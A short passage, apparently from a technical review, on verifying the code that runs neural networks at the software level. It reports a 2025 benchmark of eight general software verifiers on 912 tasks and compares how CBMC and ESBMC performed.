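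Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but only 162 right ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks.
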